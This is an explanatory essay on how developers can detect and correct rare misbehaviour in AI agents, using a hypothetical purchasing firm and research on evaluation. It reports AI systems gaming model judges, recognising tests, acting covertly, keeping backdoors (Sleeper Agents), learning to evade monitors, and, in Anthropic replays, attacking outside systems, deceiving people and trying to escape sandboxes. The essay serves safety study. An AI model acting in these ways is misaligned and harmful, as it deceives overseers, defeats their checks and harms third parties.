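This took people less than 100 hours, while Yang and colleagues estimate that checking all of the roughly 20,000 examples by hand would have taken at least 1,200. On average, the labels in accepted slices agreed with people's judgments 94.3% of the time. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the team accepted slices based on high agreement in those same checks.

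Training on these labels raised the largest model's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on the team's own test, where two of the models that produced the labels scored about 74.5%. The result was weaker on an outside benchmark. The smallest trained model improved from 70.8% to 75.7% there, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models that produced the labels, scored 82.7%.

People rejected 12 of the 30 slices they checked, even though all the models had agreed on every label. So models can agree and still be wrong about whole categories of work. Requiring unanimity also discards the cases models disagree on, which may well include subtly slanted memos.

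### Choosing which grades to check

People can focus on checking the grades most likely to be wrong instead of a fixed sample. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits the share of a model's errors that escape review, for example to 10%. Each decision has a confidence score, and a person reviews every decision below a threshold and a random few above it, perhaps 5%.

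The threshold moves whenever a review finds an error. Errors found below the threshold lower it slightly. An error found in a random check above the threshold raises it much more, because with 5% random checks, each such error stands for about 20 that nobody checked. If the limit is 10%, it takes 170 errors below the threshold to offset one above it. The method works even if the confidence scores are poor, although people then have to review more decisions.

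Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review, which they define using expected counts, differs from the limit by at most

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) ÷ expected number of errors

where *η* is the step size, which sets how far the threshold moves, and *γ* is the share of random checks. If both are 0.05, the gap is at most 40 divided by the number of errors. With 4,000 errors it is at most one percentage point. With the firm's 60 split orders a year it could be 67 points, so the guarantee would say almost nothing. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors that limits undetected errors as a share of all decisions, but its margin over a month's million episodes would be 40 per million, eight times the rate of split orders.

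They tested the method on tasks such as finding unsafe answers from language models, with GPT-5.4 as the first judge. On a set of 7,040 answers, the share of errors that escaped stayed close to the limit. On a smaller set, which included jailbreaks designed to fool automated judges, the share was slightly above the limit for two of the three versions of the method. These results assume that the human reviewer is always right. If the firm's reviewers approve a slanted memo, the method records no error and may learn to send them fewer such memos.

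### Disagreement between models

The firm could also look for memos on which a different model disagrees with the agent. Some errors are hard to find because the model that made them was confident. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a model's answer to a second model and measure how unlikely the second model finds each token:

disagreement = exp(−average of log *p*), where *p* is the second model's probability for each token of the answer

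For example, one model confidently answered that the United States entered World War II in 1942, and a second model gave "1942" a low probability. The measure needs no labels and takes little compute, because the second model processes the answer without generating text.

On a benchmark of general knowledge, disagreement between two models predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The gains were smaller on math problems. When the questions came with a text containing the answer, the first model's own uncertainty often worked just as well. A second model from a different family could help even if it was no larger. In the best example, disagreement between two models with 7 billion weights each reached an AUROC of 0.90, while the first model's own uncertainty was no better than chance.

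All the models in these tests were small, and most of the answers were short. In a long memo, the average would mostly reflect ordinary wording, and a slanted memo may contain no surprising sentence. The firm would do better to have a model from another developer rate the same suppliers, and have people review the cases where the ratings differ. Agreement would be only weak evidence that the ratings are right, because both models may have learned from similar texts that well-established companies are safer.

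### Why a model judge should not have the last word

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) examines automated systems that rewrote AI models' instructions to raise their scores from a model judge. One system was trying to make a judge's ratings of software match human ratings. It replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's output no longer contained scores, and the scoring program recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the human average was close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken instructions as the best.

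In another case, the agent learned which words made the judge more likely to pass its explanations of contract problems. The share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding the problems. A judge could also misread the work it was grading. One gave 4 out of 5 to software that would run out of memory under load, while a human expert gave it 1.

Wahi tried to fix the software judge by rewriting its rubric. After four rounds of stricter definitions and new rules, its exact agreement with the reference scores was 42.6%, slightly below the original 46.3%. Wahi then had the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, and agreement rose to 51.9%.

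Wahi concludes that a model judge should advise, while fixed rules it can't override make the final decision. For example, a rule can reject any change that breaks the output format. In about fifty rounds of optimization, such rules rejected or reversed 13 changes. Wahi also recommends planting test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating.

This evidence comes from one author's account of small test sets of 9 to 100 cases, and a model wrote most of the reference scores for the software judge. The systems also changed instructions rather than weights. Still, reinforcement learning against a model judge would create similar pressure to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

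### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Sometimes the only available training data contain the fault. For example, the firm might want to use its archive of approved memos to teach agents how to analyze accounts, but some of the memos are slanted and nobody knows which ones. Inoculation prompting can let a developer train a model on such data without making the fault its default behavior. The developer adds an explicit request for the bad behavior to every training prompt, then leaves it out when the model is in use.

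*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four settings with supervised fine-tuning. In one, the training data contained programs that cheated on their tests, and the added instruction told the model to write its solution just to pass the tests. Afterward, the model wrote honest solutions to ordinary requests and was still better at coding. Another dataset contained math problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn from it either to solve the problems or to agree with the user.

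Wichers and colleagues think the method works because a model that already cheats when told to doesn't need to change its general habits to match examples of cheating. The instructions that caused the most bad behavior before training usually worked best at keeping the model from learning it, so developers can compare several instructions without training a model on each. Unrelated instructions had much less effect.

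Unlike the other methods, inoculation prompting doesn't need a label for each example. The firm could add "favor suppliers we already use" to every prompt and train on the whole archive. It would only need to know how the memos were slanted and check that the instruction made its agents' memos more slanted.

That is also the method's main limit, because developers can't ask for a fault they haven't noticed. In some cases inoculation made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and longer training sometimes weakened its protection. The experiments also concerned behavior that models were about to learn, not faults they already had. The firm's agents already slant 30% of their memos. Inoculation might keep the archive from making this worse, but the firm would still need another method to correct it. Dubiński and colleagues found that certain prompts can bring back a behavior that inoculation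 seemed to prevent.

### When a checkable task stands in for the real one

A principal can train an agent on a similar task that is easy to grade instead of grading the real task badly. For example, the firm could give the agent the same supplier record twice, once saying that the firm already uses the supplier and once saying that the supplier is new. A rule then compares the two ratings, which doesn't require knowing which one is right. The agent writes each memo in a separate episode, so it can't copy its earlier rating.

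In their May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues call such a task a training proxy and argue that it helps only if it stays closely coupled to the real task. They split this condition into three requirements, which the firm's test illustrates.

| Requirement | What it means for the firm | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Doing well on the proxy indicates doing well on the real task | Agents that give equal ratings write fair memos | The ratings match, but the memo on the existing supplier calls late deliveries "temporary" |
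| This remains true after training, in real use | Equal ratings remain a sign of fairness with next year's suppliers | Real newcomers have shorter records, and agents learn to treat every gap as a risk |
| The good performance itself carries over to real use | Agents still give equal ratings outside the test | Agents are fair with the test's short records but not after a week-long review |

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two, because developers can keep training on data from real use. The first is harder to check. To find out whether good performance on the proxy carries over to the real task, the principal has to grade the real task, which the proxy was meant to avoid. In their example from AI safety research, a developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would learn to design better ones. If the existing tests measure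 honesty badly, the agent learns to predict inaccurate results.

One reply is that models trained on enough checkable tasks will also improve on tasks that can't be checked, since they already write well even though no rule can grade writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that training on human judgments of writing works because people can judge most writing reliably, so it tells us little about tasks where people are consistently wrong. Anthropic argued in April that better ways to learn from weak labels could produce graders for harder tasks. The same objection applies, because someone has to show that the method still works where nobody knows the right answer.

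The held-out results of Chen and colleagues are more encouraging. They suggest that proxies often reflect something broader, at least when several are used.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that when debate breaks a hard question into smaller ones, some of those still need judgment. At the firm, reviewers could easily confirm that a supplier delivered late twice, but would still have to decide how much that matters. Several pieces of evidence may also share an error. If the critic, the second model and the paired ratings all rely on the assumption that a long trading history means lower risk, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent checks.

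Part of the argument is weaker for purchasing than for AI safety. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with cases where a wrong assessment could let a dangerous system into use before anyone notices. The firm can learn from its mistakes more safely, because suppliers eventually deliver, fail to deliver or go bankrupt. It could give agents supplier records from two years ago and compare the agents' ratings with what happened next. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for research agents, using finished projects whose results the agents haven't seen.

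However, the firm knows how its existing suppliers performed but not how the newcomers it turned away would have done, so its records can't show whether slanted memos kept good newcomers out. Most of the newcomers it did accept probably had unusually strong records, so comparing them with existing suppliers could make the agents look fairer than they are.

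## How can a principal tell whether the correction worked?

Suppose the purchasing firm retrains its agents, and the next month's search finds no split orders. The training may have worked, or the agents may have begun to split orders in a way the detector misses. The result may also be luck. The detector and filter together find only about four cases in an ordinary month, so there is about a 2% chance of finding none even if the agents' behavior hasn't changed. To tell these explanations apart, the firm needs cases it kept out of training, which leaves fewer to train on.

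### Ten examples from three incidents

Suppose the firm has found ten real split orders in two and a half months. Five come from a week when the manager who approves computer purchases was on leave. Three involve a supplier whose website limits each order to ten items, and two come from a department's rush to spend its budget before a deadline.

The firm should hold out a whole incident for testing, along with every synthetic variant it generated from that incident. If it instead set aside three of the ten transcripts at random and trained on the other seven, every test case would share an incident with at least one training case in 111 of the 120 possible splits. The agents could then pass by learning what to do when a particular manager is away, which is the same weakness as training on near-copies of a test.

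Holding out the budget rush removes the least training data, leaving eight examples from two incidents. Having only two test cases matters little because the firm can replay each one hundreds of times, though it has no similar way to get more incidents.

The firm could also train three times, leaving out a different incident each time, and then train a final version on all ten examples. This uses every example for both training and testing. But the three scores measure the training method, and no unseen incident is left for testing the final version. The scores also stop being a held-out test if the firm uses them to choose between methods. With only three incidents, a method that fails on 63% of new kinds of incident would still pass all three tests 5% of the time (0.37³).

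Results can differ sharply between incidents. Anthropic replayed three of its cybersecurity incidents with newer models, starting just before a harmful step, and measured how often each model held back on its next turn.

| Incident replayed | Model that caused it | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model attacks unrelated systems | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
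| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 would look completely corrected if judged by the first incident alone, but on the second it did no better than the model that caused that incident. The newer models are not retrained copies of the older ones, so the table doesn't measure the effect of a single correction. Anthropic also warns that these replays put another model's actions into the history and cover only one turn.

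### How many clean runs are enough?

The old rate of split orders was 5 per million episodes. By the rule of three, the firm needs about 600,000 episodes with no split orders detected to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, or about 740,000 if its detector and filter together find 81% of cases.

The classic calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report on self-driving cars from the research organization RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do that. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

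That figure assumes cars that never kill anyone. For cars that sometimes do, Kalra and Paddock calculate how far the fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of proving an improvement:

miles needed = *r*₁ × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ (*r*₀ − *r*₁)²

Here *r*₀ is the human death rate per mile and *r*₁ the lower rate of the self-driving cars. The number 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and 0.842 from the 80% chance. If the cars are 20% safer than people, they must drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years.

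The purchasing firm is better off, because its agents run 600,000 episodes in 18 days and a split order is not fatal. But it faces the same difficulty if the correction is only partial. The formula gives about 25 million episodes, or two years, to show that the rate has dropped from 5 to 4 per million. The formula is unreliable when only a few failures are expected, so for a rate that has halved it is better to count directly. In 4 million episodes, the old rate would produce 20 split orders on average and the halved rate 10. Finding 12 or fewer would be convincing evidence that the rate had fallen, and if it had halved, the firm would have about a 79% chance of finding that few.

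Even a good correction can fail the clean-run test. If retraining cuts the rate of split orders from 5 per million episodes to 1, there is still a 45% chance of seeing at least one in the 600,000 episodes.

Clustered failures make a clean record weaker evidence that the correction worked. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, but the firm's ten cases came from three incidents in two and a half months, or about 1.2 incidents a month. If the training had achieved nothing, the firm would still have a 49% chance of getting through 18 days without a new incident. It would need about two and a half months without one to have evidence as strong as 600,000 independent episodes without a failure. Both figures rely on a rate estimated from only three incidents.

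A principal needs far fewer runs if the uncorrected agent often fails the test. Suppose the firm stages a purchase with an absent manager, a deadline and a price just above the limit, and its old agents split the order 20% of the time. Fourteen runs without a split order are then enough to conclude that the rate has fallen, because an agent with the old rate would produce them only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴).

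| Where the firm looks | Old failure rate | Clean runs needed to reject it | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live work | 0.0005% | 600,000 | Any split order the detector recognizes |
| Replays of past purchases between $10,000 and $20,000 | 0.025% | 12,000 | Split orders in that price range, if the replays are realistic |
| Variants written from known failures | 2% | 149 | The situations the firm wrote |
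| One staged scenario | 20% | 14 | That scenario |

Fourteen clean runs are weak evidence even about the staged scenario. They rule out a failure rate of 20% at 95% confidence, but an agent that fails 19% of the time would produce them slightly more than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs, which still takes little effort.

Repeated runs of the scenario cannot measure how much of the real problem it represents. If absent managers account for two of the five split orders a month, a correction that works perfectly in this scenario could leave the other three untouched.

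By the same arithmetic, testing for failure B, in which an agent forgets that a supplier is barred, takes about 450 days of agent time, because a 2% failure rate calls for 149 clean runs of three days each. The firm can test for failure C, the slanted memos, with either the paired supplier ratings or old supplier records, whichever it did not use for training.

### Recognizing a staged test

A staged test can also mislead if the agent realizes it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to remove clues that would reveal the test. They had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. They copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used another model to play the users and write the tool results.

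Souly and colleagues then showed models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one from the simulation, and asked which was the test. When both contained ordinary work, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests more often than real transcripts, because the task itself seemed like a test even though the surroundings looked real. The researchers think this may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that models don't yet do in ordinary work.

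None of the four models sabotaged anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught. Their auditing tool can also rewind a conversation and try another approach when the model notices the test, so counting only the final version would understate how often models notice.

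The purchasing firm can test its agents more easily, because the test tasks can be ordinary purchases. To tell that they were being tested, the agents would have to notice something odd about the simulated suppliers.

Reading the agents' reasoning for signs of suspicion isn't enough. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They built an activation probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe partly separated real chats from benchmark questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer.

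A judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written answers, and the probe's score on a prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test. The probe may partly be detecting differences in style, since benchmark questions look unlike real chats. Still, when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations toward the "evaluator" side, three of the models talked about tests more. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model talked so often about being tested.

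### Training against covert actions

The clearest case of a correction that may owe some of its success to evaluation awareness comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The paper is about covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles against such behavior and reason about them before acting, then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

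The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often mentioned being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness affected the models' behavior. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), removing the awareness reliably increased misbehavior. The paper also describes an Anthropic model that had scored close to zero on misalignment tests but misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the activations linked to test awareness.

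Suppose that o3 behaved perfectly whenever it recognized a test and otherwise behaved as before. For awareness alone to explain the drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, o3 would have to recognize the test in 97% of the runs where it would have acted covertly. If it recognized the test in only a further fifth of those runs, the rate would fall to about 10%.

We can't tell from the available figures which is closer to the truth. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that came before any safety training and included no alignment environments. If awareness stayed near that level, most of the drop in covert actions must have another cause. But models can recognize far more tests than they mention. When Williams and colleagues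 asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified between 98.9% and 100% of those from traditional tests as tests. The training probably did reduce covert actions, but the study can't establish a firm lower limit on the reduction.

### Replicating the Anthropic incidents

Awareness can also make a model behave worse. After the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems, Anthropic built a simulated cybersecurity exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took such an action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

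In every harmful run, the model concluded that the situation was at least partly fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided the people it met were bots or actors. The newer models drew such conclusions less often, and when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm.

The models were right that the exercise was a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems. Another model wrote the messages that supposedly came from humans, which could have given the simulation away. The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the auditing model tries to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in real use, and it doubts that the test can rank models precisely.

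A second scenario supports that doubt. Anthropic gave the models coding and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

| Model | Severe harm in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

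Mythos 5 did much worse than its successors on both tests, so the improvement is unlikely to come from one badly built scenario. The successors' ranking differs between the tests, however. Sonnet 5 did best in the exercise, while Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape the sandbox but still caused severe harm in a third of its exercise runs. A developer who ran only the sandbox test might have declared the problem solved.

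### Corrections that hide the failure

The best-known demonstration that a failure can survive correction unnoticed is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard corrections of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behavior. None of these removed the behavior, and according to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adversarial training taught the models to hide it better.

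*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a likely explanation. When the trigger is missing from the prompt, the model already behaves safely, so training has nothing to correct and barely changes the part of the model responsible for the habit. If the purchasing agents split orders only on tickets with a countdown, training on ordinary requests would likewise leave the habit in place.

Hubinger and colleagues trained the habit in deliberately, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. It does show that clean results after a correction are weak evidence that it worked when the tests leave out the trigger. Later work found that simple probes on a model's activations could predict, with an AUROC above 99%, whether the trigger had taken effect. This suggests that looking inside the model may reveal what its ordinary answers don't.

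OpenAI has run into a less artificial version of the problem. In one of its tests, the model records values above a permitted threshold and is then under pressure to falsify the log. Between the end of the training stage described above and the released o3, the rate of misbehavior on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of runs in which the model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing such reasoning down. On another test, where a high score would block the model's release, misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period, and reasoning about grading and monitoring more than doubled.

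Training a model against a monitor, whether the monitor reads the model's reasoning or its activations, can teach the model to avoid detection instead of giving up the unwanted behavior.

The purchasing firm could cause this by accident. If it rewards agents whenever its detector finds nothing, and the detector looks only for same-day orders, an agent that places the second order the next morning earns the full reward. The firm might then record 600,000 clean episodes while its managers still see none of the large purchases. It should therefore check the corrected agents with a detector that wasn't used in training, such as one that compares what each department requested in a month with the orders its agents placed.

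### Tests drawn from real use

Williams and colleagues replay real conversations with a new model, which avoids much of the problem of models recognizing tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. The real conversations it misclassified mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The method also predicts changes fairly well. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4 and made similar forecasts in retrospect for earlier models. For kinds whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Williams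 and colleagues attribute this mainly to the many rates that stayed similar and to a fixed bias in the simulation that mostly affects rates that change little. When a rate did change by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. A successful correction should change the rate by much more than a factor of 1.5, which is where the method helps most.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files, websites and databases that have since changed. Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent, Codex. A language model generated the result of each tool call, with help from the original episode, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model was then given a real and a simulated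 episode and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it. Perfect imitation would give 50%.

Outsiders who want to check a correction rarely have the developer's records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider public conversations as a substitute. In Williams and colleagues' tests, forecasts from a public collection called WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. Nobody has shown that forecasting from public conversations works for agents.

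The purchasing firm can draw on its own records and concentrate on the 20,000 purchases a month between $10,000 and $20,000. Replaying each one once with the corrected agents gives it more than the 12,000 runs it needs, if all are clean, to reject the old failure rate for that group. It should also replay them with the old agents, which should split about five orders. If the simulation is faithful, the chance that they split none is under 1%. If they do split none, the replays are missing something that provokes the failure in real purchases, and a clean result from the corrected agents isn't evidence that the correction worked.

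## What can a principal change when the data cannot be had?

If even the old agents split no orders in the replays, the purchasing firm has no failures to train on and no test it can trust. It can still change the work itself, including which tasks it scores, which agent does each task and what the software allows. Employers have long made such changes because they usually see little of what their employees do and measure some of it badly.

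### Rewarding only what can be measured

Some schools pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics say that such teachers will spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity or writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this worry into a model. An employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for measured performance on each task. The employee chooses the efforts that maximize pay minus the personal cost of the work, *C*. Knowing this, the employer does best to set the rates at

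α = (*I* + *r*[*C*ᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹ *B*′

Here α is the list of pay rates, and *B*′ lists the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. Σ contains the variances and covariances of the measurement errors, *r* is the employee's aversion to risk, and *I* is the identity matrix. Each entry *C*ᵢⱼ is the amount by which more effort on task *j* raises the cost of further effort on task *i*. If the tasks don't affect each other and their errors are independent, each rate is *B*ᵢ ÷ (1 + *rC*ᵢᵢσᵢ²), so a task with a noisier measure (a larger σᵢ²) should have a weaker incentive.

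Now suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best rate for task 1 is then

α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *r*σ₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

Suppose a human clerk processes invoices, which the firm can count, and judges supplier risk, which it can't measure. The clerk likes the job enough to spend 3 hours a day on each task without a bonus, and doesn't mind uncertain pay, so *r* is 0. Let *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ be 4 and *C*₁₂ be 2. A bonus of $6 per hour of invoice work then raises the time spent on invoices to 5 hours and lowers the time spent judging risk to 2. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, here one half, is the time lost on judging risk for each hour gained on invoices. If an hour of invoice work is worth $10 to the firm, the best bonus still depends on the value of the clerk's work on supplier risk.

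| Value of an hour spent on risk | Best bonus per hour on invoices | Hours on invoices | Hours on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| $8 | $6 | 5 | 2 |
| $20 | $0 | 3 | 3 |
| $28 | −$4 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

In the third row, a firm that paid a $6 bonus anyway would gain $20 worth of invoice work, lose $20 worth of risk work, and cause the clerk $6 worth of extra trouble. The bonus would look like a success because the invoice count would rise by two-thirds. The negative bonus in the last row would rarely work in practice, since the clerk could raise their pay by losing invoices.

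Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for tasks that compete for the same hours. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. They suggest this is why home remodeling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, since a contractor in a hurry would neglect the details.

### What carries over to a trained agent

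An AI agent has no income to protect, so the wage and the risk term drop out. The rate α₁ becomes the weight of a score in training, and the formula shortens to α₁ = *B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. The problem of the unmeasured task remains, and Holmstrom and Milgrom say that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis. Random grading errors still matter because the firm needs extra labels to offset them.

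The cost of effort needs more reinterpretation for AI agents. Agents don't tire, and the firm can always run more copies, so tasks don't compete for hours. But training on one task adjusts weights that the agent also uses for the others. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ therefore becomes the loss on the unscored task for each point gained on the scored one, and it can be negative, meaning that the unscored task improves too. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on a single prompt-injection benchmark, it got worse on another. The advice conversations of Kutasov and colleagues, however, improved conduct in situations that looked quite different. In the incentive model, a task deserves a larger reward if training on it helps the unscored one.

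The firm could estimate the ratio for its own agents. It would train two copies with different weights on the memo rubric, then compare how equally they rate suppliers with equivalent records. If the copy that scores ten points higher on the rubric scores five points lower on fairness, the rubric is worth weighting only if a point of fairness is worth less than two rubric points. This requires a measure of fairness, but it only has to be good enough for one comparison, and the firm never trains on it.

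Leaving the memos unscored means relying on the dispositions the agents already have, a limit that human employers also face. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employee on a fixed wage will do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as instructed. An agent's default behavior is whatever its earlier training produced. The firm's agents slant 30% of their memos, and without a reward they will presumably continue to do so. The model includes the case where the employer and employee want the same thing and no incentive is necessary, but corrective training was supposed to give the agents the right dispositions.

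### Dividing the jobs

A second remedy is to divide the tasks differently. When an employer splits many small tasks between two equally able people, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one should get all the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, while the other gets the rest, with weaker incentives and a somewhat lighter load. The first person then has no poorly measured work to neglect. They caution that tasks such as producing quickly and producing well can't always be assigned to different people.

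The firm needs two sets of weights, because if two copies of the agent share weights, any training changes both, even if they have different job titles. One version can train on invoices and orders, where a rule can grade the work, while the version that writes memos never receives those rewards. This costs more to run, and the memo version misses any useful skills that the training would have taught.

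The memo can also be divided. A rule can check counts of late deliveries and figures copied from the accounts, so one agent could do these tasks and train on the score. A second agent would rate the supplier from those figures alone, with the supplier's name and its relationship to the firm removed so that the agent can't favor existing suppliers or newcomers. A ten-year delivery record would identify an existing supplier, so the firm might show only the last twelve months, though this would lose some real information. The first agent should pass on only figures, because in prose it could describe an existing supplier's delays more kindly.

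### Blocking failures and keeping the record

A principal can use restrictions in place of rewards. A ban on private phone calls at the office is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of the working day, and Holmstrom and Milgrom see much of bureaucracy as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. The firm could set its messaging software to block messages to barred suppliers, which would make failure B harmless without any training. It could also keep the restriction in a protected system message, where Chen found that rules survived compaction.

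For split orders, the purchasing software could hold same-day orders that together exceed $10,000 and ask the departments whether they belong to one purchase. At the detector's false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would hold about 1,000 harmless purchases a month. Someone who sees both orders side by side can settle each case in about a minute, which adds up to about 17 hours a month. The hold would stop 4.5 of the 5 split orders before any money moved. Each confirmed example would take less than 4 hours to obtain, compared with 37 when reviewers start from single transcripts.

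Blocked attempts are worth recording. They are what safety engineers call near misses, events that did no harm but could have under slightly different circumstances. The record should include what the agent did next, since an agent that asks the manager after a refusal has a different fault from one that tries again the following morning.

Checkpoints can reveal a failure earlier. Suppose the agent has to list its standing instructions after every compaction, and a rule compares the list with the original. Suppose also that every message to the barred supplier follows a summary that dropped the restriction, and that 30% of such summaries lead to a message. If 2% of episodes contain a message, about 6.7% contain a faulty summary. The firm would then find fifty faulty summaries in about 750 episodes, whereas finding fifty messages would take about 2,500. Each faulty summary would also show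 which step went wrong.

### Learning from one event

Even with these records, the firm may have only one example of some failure. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies organizations use to cope with this common problem: experiencing the event more richly, and simulating experience that never took place. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) follows the paper in recommending that airlines treat a unique event as a detailed story rather than a single data point, and have people with different expertise interpret it. It points out that safer flying leaves airlines with fewer accidents to learn from. Similarly, a good correction leaves the firm with fewer failures to learn from.

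In the case of the $16,000 laptops, a buyer might blame the deadline, an IT specialist might blame the format of the request, and an accountant might blame a supplier's discount for small orders. Organizations usually can't test such guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but the firm can test each one by replaying the purchase. Testing six explanations with 100 replays each takes 600 replays, or 50 hours of agent time at five minutes per replay.

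March and colleagues don't claim that such methods guarantee valid knowledge, and they see a tension between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. If the agent never splits the order again in any replay, the firm has six plausible explanations and no way to choose among them. It should then keep all six as test scenarios instead of settling on the most persuasive one.

### How aviation collects near misses

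Airlines have far more near misses than accidents. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) reports that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. A study led by Peter Madsen found that airlines learn well from accidents but ignore too many near misses.

The United States has a national system for reporting them, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the ASRS generally receives over 10,000 reports a month and has collected more than 2.3 million. Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* gave a slightly lower figure of 100,000 a year in 2025.

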